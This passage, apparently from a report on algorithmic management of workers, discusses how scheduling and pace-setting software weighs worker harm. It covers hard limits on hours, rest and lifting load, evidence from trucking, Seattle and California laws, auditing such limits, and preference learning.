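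But legal protection varies widely by place and has large gaps. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, cites OECD figures that 67% of US firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Stan attributes the difference to the law, but a seventh ten-hour day is equally tiring in both places. Even in Europe, most of these tools are not AI, so the EU's AI Act may not apply to them. Aloisi and De Stefano add that the Platform Work Directive protects only platform workers. They want the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission was preparing in late 2026, to require employers to assess health risks before introducing any such system and to suspend systems that prove harmful.

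Defenders of this view can reply that legislators, not programs, should fill the gaps. But the law contains duties that no program can follow mechanically. British employers, for example, must protect workers' health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. To decide whether it is reasonable to leave the packer at home, someone has to compare the harm with the lost output. So even an employer who only wants to obey the law has to give welfare some weight.

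### Pricing harm and refusing to price it

A firm could instead count harm to workers as a cost at its full value, whoever bears it. In the pace example, this means setting w to 1, so the program compares $300 of output with $400 of harm and leaves the shift unfilled.

But if the order is urgent and the output is worth $500, the same program calls the packer in. The firm gains $340 and the packer ends up $240 worse off, so the total rises by $100 but the packer bears a loss. The firm could compensate the packer by paying $400 for the shift, which would leave the packer no worse off and the firm still $100 ahead. That works for a tiring Saturday if the firm actually pays, but money can't undo a permanent back injury.

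Some people therefore think that certain harms, such as lasting injury or humiliation, should not be for sale at any price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that people cannot fully trade some of the things they value, such as fair treatment or caring for their own children. The moral claim goes further than this point about the limits of markets, because it implies that the program should not offer the packer a dangerous shift even if the packer would accept it for $1,000.

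Taken literally, a ban on risking lasting injury would close the warehouse, since every shift carries some risk. Its defenders therefore need a specific limit, such as no more than six days in a row. Any limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and they still prevent crashes. A fixed limit also spares tired people from negotiating over their own health every weekend. Emergencies are harder, because if the boxes contained medicine that patients needed that night, most people would probably want the program to ask the packer to work. The case for refusing to trade away workers' health is therefore strongest when the only gain is ordinary profit.

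### Filling gaps as a decent supervisor would

A decent human supervisor wouldn't need a rule to leave an exhausted colleague at home. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some facts, such as how tired someone was. The reward functions designers give AI agents are incomplete for similar reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider this incompleteness routine and largely unavoidable.

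A robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room would knock over a vase in its path, because the reward covers only boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and custom add implied terms to the contract, so a careless mover might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

An instruction to fill Saturday's shifts leaves out exhaustion, just as the robot's reward leaves out the vase. A decent supervisor would still assume the instruction had limits. They might look for someone else, ask whether the packer felt able to work, or run the shift one person short.

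But customs vary, and some are bad. If everyone at a warehouse works seven days a week before Christmas, a program that learned from past supervisors would call the packer in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not propose building one community's norms into AI, and they think doing so is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They also describe cases where breaking the vase may be right, such as when the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients.

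A program could avoid copying bad habits by consulting standards from outside the workplace, such as court rulings, safety guidance and collective agreements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need tools for this, but they present the idea as a research agenda. It is especially hard to apply to a coded scheduler. A language-model supervisor could at least read the guidance, but a coded scheduler can't interpret instructions, so an engineer would have to turn each implied duty into a formula in advance and would again have to foresee everything.

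### Leaving the weight to bargaining

Workers and employers could also negotiate the weight. A collective agreement might make a seventh day voluntary, double the pay and ban penalties for refusing. The program would offer the packer $320, and the packer could decide that it wasn't enough. Workers know more than a vendor does about how tiring the job is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that people's assessments of their own welfare cannot by themselves produce a coherent measure of social welfare. A group has to decide collectively which values to pursue, and bargaining is one way to do so.

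In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested a milder form of this for the OECD. The experiment, in three German manufacturing firms, used a simulated algorithmic management system that researchers could alter in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of works councils, which represent staff, discussed how the system should work. They agreed on a design they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality.

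Participants in the experiment were judging a simulation when they reported better job quality, so Aloisi and De Stefano overstate the result when they cite it as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. German works councils also have legal powers over workplace technology that many workers elsewhere lack, so agreement may be harder to reach in other countries. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The experiment does show that managers and workers can find a design that both prefer, which is evidence against the idea that any gain for workers must reduce the firm's output.

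Bargaining favours those who can afford to walk away, so a packer with rent due will accept worse terms than one with savings. The software can also weaken workers' position. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) studied a conventional workplace where managers had not set out to build a surveillance regime, and found that algorithmic management still centralised knowledge and left workers with less power. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they first hear about a system shortly before the firm installs it. Families and public health systems, which bear part of the harm, usually take no part in the bargaining.

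The law can correct some of this by setting minimum terms and giving workers' representatives access to the system's criteria. Some US unions already negotiate over such software, though most US workers have no union. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed these unions' members about the resulting contract terms.

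A sensible approach combines several of these views. Harm that pay can make up for should count at full value, because a lower weight lets the firm profit from shifts that do more harm than good. Lasting injury needs a limit. Workers and employers can probably set the price and the limit better than a software vendor can, as long as the law prevents desperate people from bargaining away basic protections.

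### Injury records, turnover and surveys

All of this requires a way to measure how badly a schedule or pace affects people. Injury records are an obvious place to start, because outsiders can check them against medical or insurance files. But they show harm only after it has happened. They also miss exhaustion that never leads to an injury, and they miss unreported injuries, which the survey of Amazon workers suggested were common.

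Injury counts at a single site also vary a lot by chance. Suppose a warehouse with 200 full-time workers averages 10 injuries a year. Even if nothing changes, the count will be below 7 or above 13 in about one year out of four. If a faster pace raised the average to 12, a manager couldn't detect the change from one year's records.

Firms already record who quits, and people can quit long before they have a recordable injury. But turnover depends on how a job compares with the alternatives. Workers stayed longer when pay rose in the warehouses that Emanuel and Harrington studied, so low turnover may reflect good pay in a job that still wears people out. People also quit less in a recession because other jobs are scarce, even though the work is no easier. Turnover data therefore don't distinguish workers who are happy to stay from those who can't afford to leave.

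Surveys can ask directly about exhaustion, autonomy and dignity, but people may get used to bad treatment or expect little from a particular boss. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in a customised version of the video game Minecraft. Participants had ten minutes per attempt to craft an iron pickaxe while a visible manager watched. After each attempt, they received an evaluation and a wage based on it. They then rated the evaluation's fairness and reported their motivation before trying again. People with an AI manager accepted lower pay without losing motivation, so an employer that measured only motivation would have missed the lower pay.

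### What workers would pay to avoid a bad schedule

Economists often infer the value of a working condition from how much pay people would give up for it. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, did this while hiring for a national US call centre. About 7,000 applicants in 68 metropolitan areas read two job descriptions and chose the one they would take if both were available. In the main comparisons, one job was always 40 hours a week on site, Monday to Friday, nine to five. The other differed in one or more ways, such as having the employer set the hours each week with one week's notice, including evenings and weekends but not nights. Mas and Pallais randomly varied the difference in pay between the two jobs, up to $5 an hour.

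Mas and Pallais found that the average applicant would give up 20% of their pay, or $3.20 of a $16 hourly wage, to avoid a schedule set by the employer at short notice. Almost 40% would refuse a job with that schedule even if it paid 25% more than one with regular hours. Mas and Pallais attribute this dislike to evening and weekend work, not to unpredictability. Giving workers more notice of the same shifts would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

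Some of the choices were also mistakes. In one test, a job's description said it was unavailable and told applicants to choose the other job, but 13% chose it anyway. People choosing at random would pick it half the time, so about 26% weren't paying attention. If 60% of all applicants chose the regular job, the share among those paying attention would be (0.60 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.26), or about 64%. This correction has little effect on the average price, but it changes estimates of how many people have very strong preferences.

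Such prices understate the harm to people with few options, because the prices depend on what people can afford as well as how much they suffer. Suppose two packers would suffer equally from working on Sunday. One has savings and would pay $60 to avoid it. The other is behind on the rent and would pay only $20. A program that minimises harm measured this way will pick the poorer packer every Sunday. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same effect in markets generally, where a person who starts with little gets a low weight in the social welfare that trade maximises.

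Market wages can be even more misleading. If pay made up for bad conditions, people with irregular schedules should earn more than similar people with regular ones. In US data from 2001 and 2004, workers whose schedules were both irregular and inconsistent earned about 8% less, or about 3% less after Mas and Pallais adjusted for industry. A program that used these wages to estimate what workers value would rate irregular hours as desirable. More likely, people with less choice end up with both worse pay and worse schedules.

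A firm can correct for differences in wealth by assigning the same price to every worker's lost Sunday. But a single price doesn't reflect how much each worker minds losing it. Women in the study, especially those with young children, valued avoiding irregular schedules more than men did. A preference model fitted to individual workers could capture some of these differences, though it would need more data about each person.

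### Measuring exhaustion without more surveillance

A firm that wants to know whether the packer is exhausted can check the hours worked, ask the packer, or use a sensor that tracks heart rate or eye movements. A sensor might detect exhaustion in someone who slept badly after a normal week, which the roster would miss. But it also reveals far more about the packer's body and private life. Privacy and autonomy are part of a worker's welfare, so measuring wellbeing can reduce it. Eurofound's findings on automated monitoring and exhaustion are another reason for caution.

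Often the firm doesn't need a sensor, because the roster already shows who has worked six ten-hour days in a row. An anonymous survey could establish that most people are exhausted after such a week. That would be enough to justify a rule, even though it can't show how a particular packer feels. To allow for individual differences, the firm could let people refuse extra shifts without giving a reason. This requires no health data, but it works only if refusing doesn't lower a worker's rating, and it does little for someone who needs the money.

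EU law restricts some kinds of measurement. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, as *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. Fines became enforceable on 2 August 2025, according to *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

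The European Commission's guidelines on this ban, published in February 2025, do not bind courts. The law firm Freshfields notes that they class anger, sadness and fear as emotions but exclude physical states such as fatigue and pain. The ban would therefore let an employer use a camera to detect that the packer is tired but not that the packer is miserable, although data protection law would still apply. The distinction is hard to apply to burnout, which affects both energy and mood.

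The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice patterns or the way someone types. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that a call centre may not track its agents' emotions this way, but may use such a tool for their personal training if the results don't reach the HR department. Sentiment analysis that uses only the words in a transcript seems to fall outside the ban, even if it produces the same result about an agent's mood. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers tools that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as software that mainly transcribes meetings.

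### When the wellbeing score becomes a target

Even an accurate wellbeing score can stop being useful once a manager or a program has a reason to raise it. Suppose nine packers rate their wellbeing at 7 out of 10 and an exhausted colleague rates theirs at 2. The average is 6.5. A program that maximises the average could give the exhausted packer a rest, but it could also stop offering them shifts. That would remove them from the survey and raise the average to 7 without making anyone feel better.

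Managers can inflate the scores on a welfare survey by holding it after a quiet week or hinting that low scores will mean trouble for the team. Workers may exaggerate their exhaustion if it gets them better shifts, which would leave honest colleagues with the worse ones.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a similar example from car repair, where rewarding mechanics for completed repairs encourages them to mislead customers about what needs fixing. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, they suggest weakening or dropping such rewards. In a warehouse, their suggestion favours reducing the reward for speed over adding a large bonus for good survey results.

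The firm could also keep the score out of the program's objective and use it only as a check. If an independent, anonymous survey showed exhaustion rising along with output, a manager would have reason to lower the targets. The survey should include people who have recently left, so that a program or a manager can't improve the result by getting rid of exhausted workers.

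## Hard limits on pace, hours and schedules

A program needs only the roster to enforce a hard limit on schedules, such as keeping a packer from working seven days in a row. Such limits could already cover many workers. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2024) reports that 34% of 1,273 US workers surveyed that year said an automated system set their schedule at least some of the time.

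### How a limit enters a scheduler

Suppose a shop has an early shift from 6:00 to 14:00 and a late shift from 14:00 to 22:00 every day, which makes 14 shifts a week. Each shift needs one person and is worth $200 to the shop before wages. Ana costs $120 a shift and Ben costs $160. (All these figures are invented.) Let x(i, s) be 1 if worker i gets shift s and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the roster that maximises the shop's profit, which is the sum over all workers and shifts of

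(200 − wage of i) × x(i, s).

If the only rule is that no shift has more than one person, the program gives all 14 shifts to Ana, because she is cheaper. She works 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and the shop makes $1,120. An engineer can prevent this by adding three constraints:

- Hours: 8 × (number of shifts worker i gets in a week) ≤ 40.
- Rest: x(i, s) + x(i, t) ≤ 1 for any two shifts s and t with less than 10 hours between them.
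- Notice: x(i, s) keeps its published value for any shift that starts within 14 days.

The rest rule forbids working both shifts on one day or an early shift right after a late one. Under these rules, the program's best schedule gives Ana and Ben five shifts each and leaves four empty, for a profit of $600.

The shadow price of a limit is how much the objective would rise if the firm loosened the limit by one unit. If Ana could work a sixth shift, the shop would earn another $80, so the shadow price of her limit is $10 an hour. The shadow price of Ben's limit is $5 an hour. These are averages over a whole shift, because the shop schedules eight hours at a time and can't use a single extra hour. The rest rule has a shadow price of zero, because two people with five shifts each can easily get their rest.

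A high shadow price can mean that the firm has too few staff. If the shop hired a third person at Ben's wage to fill the four empty shifts, a sixth shift for Ana would only replace one of the new hire's. That would save the shop $40 instead of earning it $80, so the shadow price of her limit would halve.

The shadow price measures only what the limit costs the firm. A sixth shift would also earn Ana $120 in wages, but it would tire her. The firm's gain and her wages add up to $200, so the limit does more good than harm that week only if the shift would do her more than $200 of harm.

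A notice rule works a little differently because its cost depends on what the shop learns after publishing the roster. Suppose a new forecast shows that Ana's Saturday shift will bring in only $100, less than her $120 in wages. Without the rule, the program cancels the shift, saving the shop $20 and costing Ana the $120. With the rule, she works as planned and the shop loses $20.

Some laws make employers pay for late changes instead of banning them. If the shop had to pay Ana $60 for a cancellation, the program would keep the $100 shift but cancel one worth only $50, since cancelling would save $70 after the payment. Engineers may also code a limit as a large penalty in the objective, because a program with strict rules can fail to find any roster when too few people are available. But a $500 penalty stops the program only until a shift is worth more than that. A written rule for a language-model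 supervisor may be weaker still, since the model can stop applying it.

### How a faster pace lowers the safe load

A limit on pace needs a number, and for lifting there is a well-established way to calculate one. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes an equation for the heaviest load that nearly all healthy workers could lift for up to eight hours a day without a higher risk of back pain. Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg (1994), in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, give it as

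recommended weight limit = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM.

Each multiplier is 1 under ideal conditions and lower otherwise. Distances are in centimetres.

| Multiplier | Value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HM | 25/H | H, the horizontal distance from the ankles to the hands |
| VM | 1 − 0.003 × \|V − 75\| | V, the height of the hands above the floor |
| DM | 0.82 + 4.5/D | D, the vertical distance the load travels |
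| AM | 1 − 0.0032 × A | A, the angle in degrees between the load and the front of the body |
| FM | from a table | lifts per minute, hours of lifting and height |
| CM | from a table | how good the grip is |

If a packer lifts boxes with good handles from a shelf 75 cm high to a bench at 100 cm, without twisting, and holds them 40 cm in front of the ankles, HM is 25/40, or 0.625, and every other multiplier except FM is 1. The limit is then 14.4 kg before accounting for pace. The next table shows the limit for a packer who lifts for most of an eight-hour shift, and the lifting index (the weight of the box divided by the limit) for a 6 kg box. An index above 1 means the job is hazardous for some workers.

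| Lifts a minute | Lifts an hour | FM | Weight limit | Index for a 6 kg box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 0.55 | 7.9 kg | 0.8 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.35 | 5.0 kg | 1.2 |
| 7 | 420 | 0.22 | 3.2 kg | 1.9 |

The box is within the limit at 180 lifts an hour but not at 300. Above ten lifts a minute, the equation allows no load for a shift this long. A faster pace can also lower the limit indirectly, because people in a hurry may twist instead of taking a step. A 45-degree twist would reduce the limit at 300 lifts an hour from 5.0 kg to 4.3 kg.

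Shorter stretches of lifting can also make the job safer. If the packer lifts for no more than an hour at a time and then does light work for at least as long, FM at five lifts a minute rises from 0.35 to 0.80, and the limit rises to 11.5 kg. A scheduler could therefore keep the pace and rotate people between jobs, as Amazon did in its trial with pickers.

A firm that codes the equation into its software has to combine tasks correctly, because checking each task separately can miss most of the strain. Waters and colleagues work through a warehouse job with three sizes of box and eight lifts a minute in total. The three tasks have indexes of 1.4, 1.6 and 0.6 when assessed separately, but the combined index is 3.6, which would be physically stressful for nearly all workers.

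The equation also doesn't apply to one-handed lifting, very fast lifting or more than eight hours of lifting. It assumes the job involves little walking, carrying or pushing. So it can't set a safe rate for someone who picks small items with one hand through a ten-hour shift. A worker with an existing back injury may also need a lower limit than the one it gives.

### One cap for two kinds of worker

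A given pace hurts some people more than others, which the pace example has so far ignored. Suppose the invented warehouse employs equal numbers of sturdier and more vulnerable pickers. At a pace of r picks an hour, the harm per shift is 0.0025 × (r − 200)² dollars for sturdier pickers and 0.01 × (r − 200)² dollars for more vulnerable ones. Each extra pick an hour still earns the firm $1 a shift, and the program still gives harm no weight.

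| Rule | Sturdier: pace and net gain | More vulnerable: pace and net gain | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap below 400 | 400, $100 | 400, −$200 | −$50 |
| Cap at 280 | 280, $64 | 280, $16 | $40 |
| Ideal pace for each | 400, $100 | 250, $25 | $62.50 |

Average harm is 0.00625 × (r − 200)², so one more pick an hour adds 0.0125 × (r − 200) dollars of harm. At r = 280, that added harm equals the $1 the extra pick earns, so 280 is the best single cap. The shadow price of the cap is also $1 per picker per shift, but loosening it by one pick an hour would do about $0.40 of harm to a sturdier picker and $1.60 to a more vulnerable one.

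The cap therefore prevents the worst outcome but isn't the right limit for anyone. It costs $36 a shift for a sturdier picker, who could safely have gone faster, and still leaves a vulnerable one working 30 picks an hour too fast. Because the program gives harm no weight, it also uses the maximum as a target and runs everyone at exactly 280 picks an hour.

A firm that worries most about its vulnerable workers could set the cap at 250. This would reduce the average net gain only from $40 to about $34, while reducing the harm to a vulnerable picker from $64 to $25. A firm unsure where to set a cap may therefore do better to err on the low side. To get the full $62.50, a firm would have to find out who is vulnerable, and workers may hide their vulnerability if a slower pace means lower pay.

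### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Limiting one quantity can lead a worker or a program to make up the loss with another. The best evidence comes from US trucking, where drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. They used to record their hours on paper, which made the limit easy to break. On 18 December 2017, the government began requiring nearly all large trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which is much harder to manipulate. It had predicted that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

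In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the effects of federally mandated truck monitoring devices, using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small carriers, many of which installed the devices only when they had to, with eight large carriers that had used them for years. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

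This is probably because most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in an illegal 12 hours at 55 miles an hour can cover the same distance in a legal 11 hours at 60. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict something like this, since the devices monitored hours but not safe driving and did not change how drivers were paid.

Raw counts from an earlier version of the study, which the researchers described in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, fit this explanation. Weekly unsafe driving violations rose by over 40% among independent owner-operators, from 248 to 356, and by 6.5% at large carriers. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and fell slightly at large carriers.

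The comparison is limited because small and large carriers differ in many ways, and the data end nine months after the rule took effect, so drivers may have adapted since. *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, in the trade magazine CCJ, reports a competing claim that speeding violations fell across the industry. It attributes the fall to many fleets buying logging devices as part of systems that also report a truck's speed to the office. The two findings could both be true if a fall at fleets that track speed outweighed a rise among owner-operators, who have no office watching them.

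Regulators could respond by limiting speed as well, but a second limit can have side effects too. US regulators proposed speed limiters for heavy vehicles and later withdrew the proposal. *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), from the trucking regulator FMCSA, says the reason was that trucks become a hazard when they have to go slower than the traffic around them. The agency is now testing whether drivers would be safer with more control over their schedules. Scott and his co-authors had also suggested studying more flexible hours, because small carriers lose much of their legal driving time waiting for customers to load and unload.

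Some platforms in China force couriers to log off after a set number of hours, but couriers who still need the money can get around the limit by switching to another app. If two apps each allowed 12 hours a day, a courier could ride for 16 without breaching either limit. Limiting each person's total hours would require platforms to share records of working hours, which would give them more data about workers who already have little privacy. It also wouldn't address the low pay that leads some couriers to work such long days. A higher rate per delivery might reduce long days more than a stricter log-off would, although some couriers would use it to earn more instead of resting.

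### Schedules people can plan around

Rules on notice and rest have a better record. In 2017 Seattle introduced a law for hourly workers at retail and food service companies with at least 500 employees worldwide. Employers must publish schedules two weeks ahead and pay extra for later changes. They must also pay extra if a worker gets less than 10 hours between shifts, as in a "clopening", where someone closes the shop at night and opens it the next morning.

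Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers before Seattle's scheduling law took effect and in each of the next two years. They compared changes in Seattle with changes among workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. The share of workers with less than two weeks' notice fell by 11 percentage points more in Seattle than in the other areas, and the share with unpaid last-minute changes fell by 13 points more. On-call shifts and closing shifts followed by opening shifts the next morning also seemed to fall, but the evidence was weaker.

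Relative to the other cities, the share of workers who slept well also rose by 11 percentage points, and the share who were happy rose by 7. The share who had recently faced hardship, such as hunger or trouble paying bills, fell by 10 points. The law had no significant effect on psychological distress.

These estimates are fairly convincing because the same employers appear on both sides of the comparison. But the researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had no data on whether trends in Seattle already differed before the law. When they compared Seattle with places just outside the city limits, the effects were somewhat smaller, perhaps because employers had changed their practices there too. The law also combined several rules, so longer rest might explain the better sleep, and extra pay for late changes some of the fall in hardship. The results therefore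 don't contradict Mas and Pallais, who found that applicants disliked evening and weekend work more than unpredictability.

Harknett and colleagues also predicted that the share of workers who sleep well would rise from 31% to 80% if all six kinds of unpredictability they measured disappeared. The law had reduced the average number of kinds a worker faced by only 0.5, from nearly three. The prediction therefore assumes that the benefit continues at a similar rate over a change about six times as large, which makes it much less reliable than the 11-point gain they measured.

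Two years after Seattle's law requiring two weeks' notice of work schedules took effect, over 40% of the workers it covered still got less. A legal limit protects people only if employers follow it, and an employer whose scheduling software publishes rosters ten days ahead will break this law every week.

*The Stable Scheduling Study*, by Williams, Lambert and colleagues, tested employers' common objection that they can't give stable schedules because customers are unpredictable. Working with the clothing retailer Gap in 2015 and 2016, the researchers randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago to adopt five practices, including more consistent shift times, an app for swapping shifts and a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for some part-time staff. All 28 stores already gave two weeks' notice and had stopped using on-call shifts, so the experiment measured the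 value of stability beyond what a notice rule provides.

Changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in a store's weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which sent inaccurate information about deliveries, changed promotions at the last minute and arranged visits by senior staff. A retailer could therefore lower the shadow price of a notice rule by planning deliveries and promotions better.

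*Doing Well by Doing Good*, an analysis of the same experiment, found that the practices also raised productivity by 5.1%, as sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the productivity gain to staff serving customers better and arriving late less often. One manager said that someone who works every Tuesday knows which signs to put up.

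The gain may not come entirely from stability, because some stores also received extra staff hours at times when the researchers expected more staff to raise sales. Gap helped fund the study, and 28 stores is a small sample. Managers could also choose how far to follow each practice, so the experiment didn't test hard limits. It does show that a scheduler that keeps adjusting shifts to save wages can cost a shop money.

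### Quotas in California's warehouses

California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, regulates quotas at large warehouses without setting a maximum pace. Proskauer's *New California Law Imposes Strict Limits on Warehouse Distribution Centers* (2021) explains that it covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and the possible consequences of missing it, and they may not require workers to meet a quota that prevents them from taking breaks or following safety laws. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *AB 701 Legislative Report* adds that a quota may be unlawful if workers have to skip trips to the toilet to meet it.

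This approach can adapt to very different jobs, but a program can't apply it directly. An engineer would have to convert "leaves time for breaks" into a number. If a quota were 2,700 items for a ten-hour shift, software that divided it by ten hours would set the rate at 270 an hour, but a worker who took an hour of breaks would have to reach 300. A quota could also leave plenty of time for breaks and still require a pace fast enough to injure someone's back.

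Enforcement has so far concentrated on disclosure. In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses near Los Angeles. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* explains that the citations were for failing to provide written quotas, at $100 per violation. Fortune (2024) reported that the state also accused Amazon of working people so hard that it put their safety at risk, but the citations were not for that. SHRM's *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law* reports that the commissioner rejected Amazon's claim that it has no quotas, and that Amazon appealed.

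The fine doesn't show whether the law has made warehouses safer. Disclosure may help, because a worker who knows the quota can challenge it and doesn't have to guess how fast to work. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the commissioner also contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those breaking the law correct their practices, so the citations may understate the law's effect. A proper evaluation would compare injuries in California's warehouses before and after 2022 with injuries at the same companies' warehouses in states without such a law, much as the Seattle study compared schedules.

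The size of a fine also matters if a firm treats it as a cost. In the pace example, raising the pace from a legal cap of 280 to 400 earns the firm an extra $120 a shift. A fine of $100 for each shift above the cap wouldn't stop a program that maximises profit, even if inspectors caught every breach. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1,200 to deter it.

*CA AB701* also recognises that employers can undo one protection by weakening another. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature notes that workers don't get the full benefit of a higher minimum wage if their employer raises the quota to make up for it.

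### How to audit a limit

An auditor can start by comparing the limits in the code with those in the law and in medical guidance, because small differences in wording matter. A program that limits everyone to 40 hours in each calendar week can still schedule someone for eight-hour shifts from Wednesday to Sunday and then from Monday to Friday. That is ten days in a row, with 56 hours of work in some seven-day periods. If the limit is meant to prevent exhaustion, the program should check every seven-day period.

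The auditor also needs to know whether each limit is hard. One test is to give a copy of the program an order worth, say, $1 million that it can fill only by breaking the limit. If the program breaks it, an engineer has coded the limit as a penalty. The auditor can then remove so many workers from the roster that no legal schedule covers every shift. A safe program will leave shifts empty or ask a manager what to do, while an unsafe one may drop the rest rule without alerting anyone.

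Even correct code doesn't guarantee that people get their rest, because managers can override it. The auditor therefore has to recalculate everyone's hours, rest and notice from the original records of clock-ins, scans and published rosters. For the shop's notice rule, the auditor would subtract the time each worker first saw a shift from the time it began. The auditor shouldn't rely on the program's own compliance report, which may use hours that managers have edited. Signs of evasion include shifts that end just under the limit unusually often, and scans under a colleague's badge after someone has clocked out.

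Finally, the auditor should check whether limiting one demand on workers has increased another that has no limit. Limits with high shadow prices deserve the closest look, because a firm gains the most by getting around them. If hours are limited, the auditor should check pace, and if pace is limited, the weight of the items and the length of shifts. In the lifting case above, slowing the packer from seven lifts a minute to five would lower the index for a 6 kg box from 1.9 to 1.2. But if the program then assigned 10 kg boxes to make up for the lost output, the index would rise to 2.0, leaving the packer slightly worse off than before the limit.

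The auditor can separate such effects from ordinary changes in the business by comparing sites that introduced a limit with similar sites that didn't, or that already had one. The trucking study made this comparison using its eight large carriers. If it had counted only violations of the hours rules, the logging devices would have looked like a clear success.

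## Learning what workers prefer

A single cap of 280 picks an hour is too low for the sturdier pickers in the pace example and too high for the more vulnerable ones. To do better, a program needs to know how much each worker minds each condition. It can estimate this from workers' choices, then weigh their predicted discomfort against output, just as it already weighs wages against sales.

### From choices to weights

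Few people could say what a free Sunday is worth to them in dollars, but most can say which of two weeks they would rather work. A preference tool therefore shows a worker pairs of schedules and records each choice. It assumes that every schedule has a value u to the worker, found by multiplying each of its features (such as hours, pay or Sunday shifts) by a weight and adding up the results. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that the worker chooses schedule A over schedule B is

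exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the schedules have the same value, the probability is 50%. If A is worth one unit more, it is 73%, and if A is worth three units more, 95%. The model therefore allows for inconsistent answers, especially when two schedules are nearly as good as each other. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most likely.

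Suppose Ana, from the invented shop, repeatedly chooses between an ordinary week and one that also has her working on Sunday for extra pay. She chooses the Sunday week 27% of the time when it pays $40 extra and 73% of the time when it pays $80 extra. By the formula, the Sunday week is worth one unit less to her than the ordinary week at $40 and one unit more at $80. Raising the extra pay by $40 therefore adds two units, or 0.05 units per dollar. Since the first $40 also adds two units but the Sunday week is still worth one unit less than the ordinary week, losing a Sunday takes away three units, which is equivalent to losing $60.

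Suppose Ben's answers put his lost Sunday at only $10, compared with $60 for Ana. Both work five shifts a week either way, so the wage bill doesn't depend on who works on Sunday. Ana would sell $30 more than Ben that day, so a program that counts only output gives her the shift. A program that maximises output plus welfare scores Ana at 30 − 60, or −$30, and Ben at −$10, so it chooses Ben. Ana would get the shift only if she sold at least $50 more than he did.

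The program can learn from Ana's answers how much she minds working on Sunday, but not how much weight the firm owes her welfare. If the program counted welfare at half its value, Ana's lead in sales would have to exceed only $25, and she would work on Sunday after all. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* suggests that, instead of fixing the weight in advance, a firm can have an optimiser generate a range of allocations in which neither efficiency nor wellbeing can improve without the other getting worse. Someone still has to choose one, but they can see how much efficiency or wellbeing they would give up by choosing it.

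Prices in dollars, like other measures of willingness to pay, also understate how much poorer workers mind. IFOW's *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich that uses points instead. Workers state their preferences in categories such as travel and distribute points among those that matter most to them. If everyone gets the same number of points, someone who is behind on the rent has as much influence as someone with savings.

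### Models built by shift workers and drivers

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) had 25 shift workers build models of their own preferences, using a formula with the same form as Bradley–Terry. Each worker made about 28 comparisons between schedules. They made about 34 more on fairness, each time choosing which of two colleagues should get a shift.

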